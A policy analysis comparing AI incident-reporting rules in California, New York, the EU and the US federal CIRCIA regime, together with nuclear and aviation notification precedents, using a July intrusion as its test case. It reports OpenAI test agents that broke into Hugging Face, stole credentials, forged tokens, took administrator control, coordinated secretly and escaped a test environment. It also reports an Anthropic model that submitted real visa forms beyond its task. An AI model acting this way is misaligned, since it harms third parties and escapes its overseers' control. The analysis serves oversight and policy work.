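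California had also considered a wider reporting duty in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such events included a model acting on its own or a critical failure of its controls. What happened in July would have met this test more easily, although a lawyer could still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

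Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September, he was saying that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener could hold both views if he thought SB 53 was the best law available but still preferred the vetoed bill.

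#### The case for a high threshold

A narrow definition avoids trivial reports. AI agents constantly try things their developers did not intend, and most of these attempts cause no harm. If companies had to report every blocked connection or misplaced file, a small state office would have to search for the serious cases among thousands of harmless ones, and the companies' security staff would have less time to contain incidents.

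Requiring an injury is also clearer, because a company can usually tell whether someone has been injured, whereas "increased risk" is open to dispute. When Hochul signed New York's first version, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's final version follows California's law more closely.

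Broad reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting, acknowledge that a company may skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if the assessment creates a duty to report. They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

The worry about the volume of reports applies more to CIRCIA, which could cover 316,000 organisations, than to laws for the few companies that train frontier models. The report California requires is also only a few lines long. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can require such short reports for a wide range of events and keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. They also point out that officials need information to judge whether an incident shows deception or greater danger, but under the present law the developer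 has to report only if it has already reached that conclusion.

#### Near misses and internal models

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Regulators could adjust the list as they learned which events were informative, and could investigate when a first report left important questions unanswered.

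They think the most severe incidents need a rapid response, but that many others, including the Hugging Face intrusion, could be reported more slowly so that the company can focus on stopping the damage. The company might send a bare notice at once and a full account later. This is a good compromise if "at once" means within hours, because a bare notice would give an official most of what they needed to start asking questions.

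Covino and colleagues propose a standard procedure for reporting incidents that involve models a company uses internally. It would specify what a report must contain, who receives it and when it is due. They also suggest that Congress ask AI companies how often in the past year a model left its test environment, obtained credentials it had not been given, disabled monitoring or changed its own permissions. The answers would show whether the fear of trivial reports is realistic.

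A workable compromise would be to require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, even if it does no damage. That would cover the July incident and exclude routine probing that never leaves a developer's own network. It would still have missed the takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July, which was the best early warning. To include that, the definition would also need to cover agents taking administrator control of any system their developer did not intend them to control.

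In August, OpenAI called for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California still had to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of their writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

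On 4 September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois also called on the leading companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect* (2026). A pact could take effect sooner than an amended law, but attorneys general could not fine companies for ignoring it.

### Federal bills and the threat to the state laws

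Developers still have no federal duty to report incidents like the one in July. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" soon after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fortune (2026), but in a public appeal rather than a bill.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier bill introduced by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, comes fairly close. It would make developers of the most advanced models take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supply information on request. Officials could then ask about escapes during testing, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting them. There was no sign by early December 2026 that Congress had passed it.

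Other proposals could weaken the state laws. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The effect on incident reporting would depend on the new wording. If Congress overrode the state reporting duties without replacing them, developers could again choose whether to tell an American authority about an incident, unless another law required it.

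A week before New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). IAPP reports that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 continues to apply unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

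If the federal government adopts a reporting standard, officials in California and New York can recognise it if it is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that meets a recognised standard will not have to follow a separate state procedure, though New York would still require a copy of each report when the federal government receives it. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

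The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Any federal bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

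## What happens after a report arrives

SB 53 specifies what a developer must report to California and when, but requires little of the state afterward. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, and it can decide almost everything after that. European and federal law require more of the officials who receive reports. Of the three routes compared here, only the EU's rules for high-risk systems send a report directly to an authority that can order the system stopped.

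### A week to act in Europe

Once Article 73 applies, a market surveillance authority that receives a report will have seven days to take "appropriate measures". It must also immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted, according to the text on the EU's AI Act Service Desk. If the incident breached fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality regulator.

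The authority's options include recalls, market withdrawals and sales bans, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Under the AI Act's definitions, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall can include disabling one that customers already use. To stop a system already in use, an authority would therefore have to order a recall, and it would probably try milder measures first.

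In the earlier example, a grid-control tool caused a blackout on Monday the 1st and its maker had to report by Wednesday the 3rd. The authority would have to act by Wednesday the 10th. The maker told the model's developer about the fault only on the 11th, so the authority would decide before anyone knew that other products built on the same model might fail too.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. A seven-day deadline is reasonable for that purpose, but it may not cover some of the incidents where speed matters most. Latham & Watkins report that, under the draft, companies with equivalent reporting duties under other laws, such as NIS2 for critical infrastructure, would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. This would spare them a second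 report, but NIS2 reports go to a national response team or sector regulator, which may have no power over an AI product, and would not start the seven-day deadline.

Reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which supervises the most powerful ones. Article 55 gives the office no deadline for acting on these reports, whereas a national authority will have a week to respond to a report about recruitment software.

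Neither article sets a deadline for telling the public or the European Parliament. Commission officials said OpenAI had told them about the July intrusion before announcing it. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because the Commission had no duty to pass the news on.

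### California's permission to share

In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general "may transmit" a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. They do not have to share it, even if the danger is ongoing. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Because of this requirement, an official may well wait for legal advice first.

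The list of permitted recipients leaves out the victim, other developers and foreign governments. The office could probably still warn a hospital by phone, since it would be describing a danger rather than handing over the report, but the law does not require it to.

The attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), but the office that receives the reports has no duty to forward them to the attorney general. Nobody on the list has a specific power to halt a model, so the state would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

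The public would learn little about reported incidents, and only after a delay. Reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Instead, the office must give the legislature and governor anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary covering an incident reported a week later would not be due until January 2028. Because so few companies train frontier models, a summary that keeps them anonymous cannot contain much detail.

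### CISA's duty to share

CIRCIA places the most duties on the agency that receives the report, CISA. CISA must immediately review each report for a connection to an ongoing threat (GovInfo). If it finds one, it must look for technical clues, such as network addresses the intruder used, that it can anonymise and send out with advice on defence. Within 24 hours of receiving any report, it must also make the information available to the agencies responsible for the affected sector and to others the president chooses (GovInfo).

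Other federal agencies that receive cyber incident reports will have to forward them to CISA, also within 24 hours (GovInfo). If a power company reported first to another agency, the information could take up to 48 hours to pass through both steps and reach the FBI, for example.

CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter and brief congressional leaders every month. The briefings must cover intelligence gaps that make threats harder to counter. If CISA regularly received reports of suspected AI agents and could not identify the models, it should report this in the briefings.

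CISA does not have to pass a report to anyone who can stop an AI model, and no federal agency has a specific power to order a model stopped. But the statute includes technology providers among the organisations that should receive anonymised warnings. AI developers plausibly count, and they can stop their own models. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the best clue to the intruder's identity was the name of an OpenAI server. CISA could have circulated that name without revealing the victim, and OpenAI could have checked it against its own records.

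| | EU market surveillance authority | California Office of Emergency Services | CISA under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Deadline for the recipient | Measures within 7 days | None | Immediate review |
| Whom it must tell | The Commission, immediately | Nobody, apart from the yearly summary | Other federal agencies, within 24 hours |
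| When the public learns | No fixed date | Yearly summary, anonymised | Quarterly findings, anonymised |
| Must the report reach someone who can stop the system? | Yes, because the authority can order a recall | No | No |

### Who would read the reports

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe's figure of about 40 probably describes much the same team. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. A team of this size can read every report that 5 to 15 developers are likely to send. Investigating two serious incidents at once would be much harder, since three reviewers from METR and Redwood needed six days on site to study part of one.

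CISA is far larger but has lost many of its people. In August, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) put the loss at nearly 1,000. In November, Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw said that CISA had gone from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200 under the Trump administration, according to *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (Newsroom America, 2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said that CISA needs 2,800 people. At a hearing in November, he could not say how many it had but insisted that it had "not missed a mission".

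CISA was preparing to bring in about 250 people in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If Walkinshaw's figure does not already include them, the agency would still be about 350 people short of Mullin's target when the CIRCIA reports began to arrive.

There seems to be no public count of the people at California's Office of Emergency Services who can assess a report about an AI model. The office can take an urgent call at any hour because it staffs a warning centre day and night for earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. It has also recruited someone from the writing team of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which is encouraging, but that is only one person. Expertise matters more in California than elsewhere because a developer's report can be so short that the reader has to know what to ask next.

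### When early reports are wrong

Thin staffing is one reason to be careful about demanding faster or broader reports. Congress would have to change the law to shorten the 72-hour deadline, because the statute forbids CISA from requiring a report any earlier.

Another reason is that victims often misjudge an attack in its first days. In February 2024 hackers crippled Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims. Its parent, UnitedHealth, told investors that it suspected attackers linked to a foreign state, but about a week later it confirmed that a criminal ransomware group was responsible. The company first gave the health department a placeholder figure of 500 people affected, and later raised it to about 190 million.

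Hugging Face's 16 July notice was much more accurate, but its guesses about the model might still have led an official to look for a criminal group instead of calling AI companies about their tests.

Staged reporting solves much of this problem. A first notice can be useful without naming the attacker or counting the victims if it explains how the intruder got in and whether the attack is continuing. CISA has shown that incomplete information can be enough for a warning. In 2023 it sent more than 1,200 alerts to organisations that appeared to have ransomware intruders in their networks, often after tips from security researchers, so that they could act before the intruders locked their files. Greig reports that David Stern, who was most responsible for driving that programme, has since left the agency.

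Staged reporting helps less when a decision depends on a fact missing from the early report. A hospital can replace its passwords without knowing who stole them, but an official who wants to halt a model has to know which model was involved. Halting the wrong one could cut off thousands of customers from a product that had nothing to do with the attack while the intruder carried on. The worry about early errors is justified for that decision, and officials would need a quick way to check a suspicion with the developer before acting on it.

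### Too many reports

Companies told CISA that its proposed definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In 2024, CISA estimated that it would receive about 210,000 reports by 2033, or roughly 70 a day if spread evenly over eight years.

Experience with Europe's data-breach law suggests the companies have a point. The law took effect in May 2018 and gives organisations 72 hours to report breaches of personal data. That September, Britain's data protection regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not need reporting. Organisations were over-reporting, but a phone call was often enough to screen out the unnecessary cases.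 Such a line would suit AI incidents too, if the person answering knew something about AI agents.

A lower threshold would bring false alarms. In mid-November 2026, outages grounded flights across the United States and disrupted banking and email. Officials shared no evidence of a cyberattack, Newsroom America reported, and many of the failures seemed to come from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI tools had found. If companies had been required to report on suspicion alone, CISA might have received hundreds of reports that week about botched updates.

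Multiple reports about the same event can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. Overlap is probably more important for AI incidents than for bird strikes, because the victim and the developer hold such different evidence.

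### Paperwork during an attack

On the first day of an intrusion, the people who know enough to fill in a report are usually busy trying to lock the intruder out. A large bank can assign the report to someone else, but a small water company may have only one or two people who understand its network.

Duplicate reports to different agencies make this worse. CIRCIA tasked a council led by the Department of Homeland Security with reconciling the overlapping rules (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). In 2023 the council counted 45 federal reporting requirements already in force across 22 agencies, and proposed a model form and common definitions.

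A common form is a sensible remedy, provided it doesn't simply combine every agency's questions. MedWatch, the American drug regulator's reporting system, is a good precedent. Wei and Heim describe it as one main channel with different formats for different kinds of reporter. In an AI version, a victim could report what happened on its network and a developer could report what its model was doing, with both reports sharing a case number. The government could also pass more reports between agencies itself. Agencies will have to forward reports to CISA anyway, so it is hard to justify making a company write a second one during an attack.

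Companies also object to giving the government so much sensitive information. They have good reason to worry, because in January 2024 an intruder broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. Officials do not need details of a victim's weaknesses on the first day, so a short first notice would reduce both this risk and the paperwork.

### Fear of lawsuits and fines

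Companies have a financial reason not to disclose incidents. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and others later uncovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and by about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. Investors may have been punishing the secrecy, but the paper concludes that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. A purely voluntary reporting system would therefore probably miss many of the incidents that officials most need to hear about.

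CIRCIA limits how a report can be used against the company that filed it, and this legal protection will probably make mandatory reporting work better. Until CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a separate federal programme can protect voluntarily reported information from disclosure, Mascellino reports. SB 53 does not stop California's attorney general from using a developer's report in a case against that developer. A developer's lawyers therefore have more reason to edit a report to California than a cyberattack victim's lawyers will have when reporting to CISA.

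Protecting reports too strongly might let a careless company escape responsibility by confessing early. For AI incidents, it would make sense to protect the first notice from use in court but leave the logs and later findings open to investigators. The company could then ask for help before its lawyers had worked out who was to blame.

### Alerts across borders

An AI developer, the computers it uses and the victim of an incident may easily be in three different countries. Within the EU, NIS2 requires national authorities to tell other affected member states about significant cross-border incidents where appropriate, and Article 73 will bring reports about high-risk systems to the Commission. None of the laws compared here requires the AI Office to alert CISA, or California to alert the AI Office.

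The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is an attempt to connect governments and companies. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, though early reports counted six countries and ten companies. The signatories include France, Britain, Canada, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

The signatories of the Paris Call committed to information sharing and early warning, and described rapid alert systems as essential. In the detailed text, however, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism is fair on alerts,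 because the signatories set no deadline for sending one and named nobody to receive it.

Some of the wording could still be useful. The signatories want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include an event like the takeover of OpenAI's server on 5 July, even though no law clearly required OpenAI to report it. They also envisage AI companies alerting one another directly, which would have been the quickest way to pass a warning between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The developers promised to maintain ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. According to The Next Web, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a similar ability for models that cost at least $100 million to train.

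The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If French officials suspected that an OpenAI model was attacking a hospital in Lyon, they could remind the company of its promise, but they would have no such promise from Google or the American government.

Governments have made firmer commitments about other dangers. In April 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Within five months, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident could affect them. A similar agreement for AI would be most useful if it bound the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. It would also have to cover suspected incidents, because the source of an AI incident may be harder to identify. Swedish scientists could use wind patterns to trace the fallout, but investigators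 who trace an AI agent's traffic may find only a hijacked cloud account.

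## Reporting deadlines against the speed of an incident

Several delays add up before an official can act on a report:

*total delay = detection delay + attribution delay + reporting delay + handling time*

The detection delay is the time until somebody notices the incident, and the attribution delay is the time until investigators know what caused it. A legal deadline limits the reporting delay, which is the time the company then takes to tell an authority. Handling time is how long the recipient takes to read the report and pass it to someone who can act. A report can help with an emergency decision, such as halting a model, only if these four periods add up to less time than the model would take to do serious harm.

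Some of these steps can overlap. Under CIRCIA, a victim would have to report an incident before it knew the cause, so CISA could warn other companies without waiting for attribution. But nobody can halt the responsible model without knowing which one it is, so that decision has to wait until attribution is complete.

In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access across several clusters less than 13 hours after running their first commands on a Hugging Face server. An official could have prevented this only if all four delays had fitted within that time. The shortest deadline in the AI laws is 24 hours, so even a developer that noticed and understood everything immediately could have reported on time after the agents had gained this access. Companies can report sooner than the law requires, but officials cannot rely on them to do so.

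### The July intrusion against each deadline

The agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face on 11 July at 16:07 UTC, and OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July at 12:03. OpenAI therefore took about 7 days and 20 hours to detect the incident. Staff began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the two companies linked their investigations on 20 July.

The table counts the main deadlines from both the alert and the attribution, as if each law had applied to OpenAI. The American state laws allow 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Otherwise New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days. The two-day and five-day limits come from the EU's code of practice.

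| Deadline | Due if counted from the alert | Due if counted from attribution | Before the attack ended on 13 July? | OpenAI's shutdown by the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instant report) | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | No | Not begun |
| 24 hours | 20 July, 12:03 | 21 July | No | Staff stopping the test |
| 2 days | 21 July, 12:03 | 22 July | No | Test blocked |
| 72 hours | 22 July, 12:03 | 23 July | No | Test blocked |
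| 5 days | 24 July, 12:03 | 25 July | No | Model family reported shut down |
| 15 days | 3 August, 12:03 | 4 August | No | Last known version shut down |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours would have made the report arrive two weeks earlier, but still nearly seven days after the agents left Hugging Face. Even a report filed as soon as the clock started would have arrived almost six days after they left. Lawmakers can shorten only the time after the clock starts, and in July most of the delay came before that.

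A report sent immediately after the alert on 19 July would have reached an official five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the test. During those hours the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and took over one of its servers, so an order to stop the test immediately could have limited the damage. But the alert showed only some unusual use of internal credentials, so an official would have had little reason to give that order.

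The later reports could still have been of some use, because OpenAI did not find the last running version of its models until 29 July. An official who received a report on 20 or 22 July could have asked the company to prove that no related model was still running.

#### What the victim's report could have added

Hugging Face noticed the intruder much sooner than OpenAI did, although accounts differ on whether it did so on Saturday 11 July or Monday 13 July. If Hugging Face staff had recognised a serious intrusion on Saturday evening, a 24-hour warning would have reached an authority by Sunday evening, while the agents were still inside. A 72-hour report would have arrived on Tuesday, a day after they left.

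The Sunday warning would have described an unknown intruder, so it could have brought Hugging Face some help but would not have given anyone a reason to call OpenAI. Combining the victim's early detection with the developer's records would have saved the most time. If Hugging Face had spotted the name of OpenAI's server by 13 July and somebody had passed it on, OpenAI could have checked its test runs before the agents attacked the company's own cloud systems on 19 July.

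Developers have detected other incidents late too. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, companies that AI agents had breached, government evaluators and developers' own announcements. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, told Axios that companies should also be able to spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast.

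### A developer that notices but does not stop

A short deadline is much more valuable when the developer detects the problem immediately but lets the system keep running. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the first commands on 11 July at 16:07, and staff had recognised their own test but let it continue while they investigated. The detection and attribution delays would have been close to zero.

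A 24-hour report would then have been due at 16:07 on Sunday 12 July. By then the agents had held administrator access for about 11 hours, but they remained active for another 22. According to OpenAI's table of events, at 16:18 they were collecting more credentials from Hugging Face's servers in four cloud regions, including passwords for the company's production databases. They copied the private source code early on Monday. An official who read the report promptly and persuaded OpenAI to stop the agents could have prevented at least the theft of the code. A 72-hour report would have been due on Tuesday, too late to prevent anything at Hugging Face.

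The recipient would also have had to work fast on a Sunday. CIRCIA allows CISA a full day to share a report with other agencies. If the recipient had taken that long, the agents would have been gone by the time the other agencies read the report.

Something close to this happened on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced suspicious scanning to the ExploitGym test and let the test continue. If the law had required a report within 24 hours, it would have been due on 28 June, 13 days before data first left Hugging Face. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, nine days before the data left, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, the day after the agents broke in.

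No law clearly required such a report, and an official might have agreed with the on-call staff that scanning is unsurprising in a test of hacking skills. But a report would have given someone with no stake in finishing the test a chance to question the decision.

Before a legal reporting deadline starts to run, a warning also has to get through the developer's own procedures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where incidents are reported on an internal chat platform and staff then decide how intensively to investigate each one. This is a sensible way to sort minor problems from serious ones, but some time can pass before anybody decides that a worrying message describes an incident the law covers.

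### Emergency notices from nuclear plants and aircraft

American nuclear plants have to complete the same steps in minutes. *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities*, CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, requires operators to be able to assess the situation and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after instruments show that a plant has passed a preset danger level. They must be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. In the most urgent cases, the warning system is supposed to start alerting people nearby within about 15 minutes of that call. The whole sequence should take no more than about 45 minutes, compared with the nine days between the agents' first commands at Hugging Face and the discovery of whose agents they were.

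The rule also forbids operators to use the first 15 minutes as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. AI developers would face the same temptation, because a company that stops its agents quickly might persuade itself that there was no incident to report.

The operator must also call the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), immediately after the local authorities and no more than an hour after declaring the emergency. The federal regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) specifies a dedicated line for these calls. In all but the mildest class of emergency, the operator must also switch on a live data link within the hour. The operator must report less urgent events within four hours (for example, a shutdown required by the plant's operating rules) or eight hours (for example, a major loss of control-room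 instruments).

During the event, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments and whether its countermeasures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". A similar clause would suit AI developers. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using their improvised message board weeks before the intrusion, and under such a clause they would not have needed to understand this behaviour before reporting it.

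Nuclear plants must report even some warning signs of a cyberattack. According to the text on FindLaw, they have eight hours to report activity that may indicate someone is gathering intelligence or planning an attack on important computer systems. Operators record ordinary weaknesses only in their own logs. This lets a regulator learn of possible precursors without receiving a report of every software flaw.

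#### Air accidents

An aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available", according to eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. The rule sets no fixed number of hours for this first notice. It covers accidents and a list of serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire, a flight control failure or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. It also covers an overdue aircraft that the operator believes has had an accident, so the operator has to report it before anyone knows what happened.

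Damage to other people's property is enough if it exceeds $25,000, even if nobody is hurt. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion, 40,000 times as much.

The first notice contains basic facts such as the aircraft's registration, its position, the number of people aboard and the nature of the accident "so far as is known". A full report on an accident is due within 10 days. Until investigators take over, the operator must preserve the wreckage and records, and may move the wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public.

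Aviation and nuclear incident reporting have different purposes. An early call to the NTSB mainly helps it secure evidence and start investigating, since another agency decides whether to ground similar aircraft. According to its guidance, the NRC wants immediate reports of significant events because it may have to act to protect the public itself, or may need accurate information to answer public concern. An emergency channel for AI would be more like the nuclear system.

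### What makes fast notices possible

Nuclear operators can report quickly because they settle most of the difficult questions beforehand. The operator and state and local governments agree on the initial danger levels, the NRC approves them, and the operator reviews them with those governments every year. The levels are based on measurements such as the pressure inside the containment building, so a shift supervisor can compare a reading with a list instead of judging whether the public would consider the event serious.

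People are also ready to make and take the call. A nuclear plant must show that other duties will not keep shift workers from doing their emergency tasks on time, and its plan identifies the responsible outside officials by title. A duty officer at NRC headquarters takes the reports. The NTSB has an operations centre, and CustomsMobile's *Immediate notification* lists its telephone numbers with the rule. Plants rehearse their emergency plans with state and local officials and can send simulated data to the NRC during drills.

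AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent of a pressure reading. Some candidates are fairly obvious, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a system outside its task or reaching the internet from a test environment that should have no connection. OpenAI is developing internal triggers of this kind, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries. Governments could adopt similar triggers, but developers and officials would first have to agree on them, and the levels would need frequent revision as models improved.

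The call must also reach someone who can act on it. Some emergency offices answer the telephone day and night, but none of those in the United States can order a developer to stop a model. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on emergency planning, writes on its page *ai security policy* that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous threshold of ability.

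Attribution is the hardest part to copy. A reactor stays in one place under a known operator, and an aircraft carries a registration, but an AI agent may arrive through a cloud account it has hijacked. Covino and colleagues propose lasting, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and a common format for security alerts about agents. The alert format would be useful immediately. Identifiers would help trace agents that malfunction while using their normal access, but agents that steal passwords and forge login tokens, as the July agents did, could probably avoid showing one. A utility could still block agents without an identifier as suspect.

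The nuclear comparison also has limits. The NRC supervises a fairly small number of licensed plants whose dangers engineers have studied for decades, and its rules are expensive to follow. In July 2026 the NRC proposed making its emergency-planning requirements more flexible, saying this would remove "unnecessary conservatism". AI developers would cite that proposal against a 15-minute rule.

### Proposals for an urgent channel

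The White House began building a reporting channel in October 2026. Its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

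The demand followed a disclosure by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. No legal deadline seems to have prompted Anthropic to report the incident, and the public heard about it five months after the first applications.

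The task force is right to demand immediate reporting, but the demand will have little effect until someone defines an incident and names the office that receives reports. Congress also has not made such reporting a legal duty. The task force's proposal is still the most practical of the current American efforts because the reporting channel would be government-run and its designer has been named.

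#### A slower deadline with a wider trigger

A bill introduced in the US House on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), the bill, called the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days from discovery to tell the Commerce Department. The department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving a report involving a high risk of serious harm. Fines could reach $2 million.

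A slow deadline for reporting early signs of an incident can produce an earlier warning than a fast deadline for reporting injuries. The bill's seven days would have been much too slow for most of the events of July, but the bill could also cover attempts to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist a shutdown, even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI's responders discovered conduct of roughly this kind on 27 June, two days after the bill was introduced. Under the bill, their report would have been due on 4 July, a week before data left Hugging Face. California's 24-hour duty would not have applied, because nobody's life was in danger.

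The bill had not become law by early December, and the Commerce Department would still have to decide which models to cover. A seven-day deadline would give warning only if the signs appeared more than a week before the harm.

#### Clearinghouses and priority messages

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) focuses on what happens after a report arrives. It proposes a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous findings and security breaches involving models that developers use internally. The reports would come from the developers' own evaluators, hired testers, independent researchers or government partners. The clearinghouse would sort the reports by severity and send them to groups that specialise in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models.

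Each group would have instructions written in advance for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would escalate extreme cases to the National Security Council. Developers' staff could take part, but not in cases involving their own company. Deciding in advance who responds would greatly shorten handling time, but detection would still depend on the people who report. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could receive the reports and that CAISI could evaluate them, but acknowledges that neither has the authority to require reports. The scheme would start as a voluntary trial.

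Since 1959, the American Critical Information Communications system, known as CRITIC, has carried urgent national security warnings to top officials, including the president. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a warning, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting CRITIC for a government-led project to build AI with human-level abilities, letting contractors write warnings too, and using drills to prepare people to detect dangerous capabilities.

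It is a good design to let many people raise an alarm and have one office transmit it, because the office can catch obvious mistakes without making whoever wrote the warning go through a chain of command. To cover today's private developers, the right to send a warning would have to extend well beyond government contractors. It should probably include victims, who noticed first in July.

#### Plans for the response

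Some researchers have written plans for what governments should do once they are warned. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends better protection of model weights and a stronger safety culture at developers. The American think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the government must be ready to contain major AI incidents, and finds that the administration's AI Action Plan does not fully specify who would do what and with which powers.

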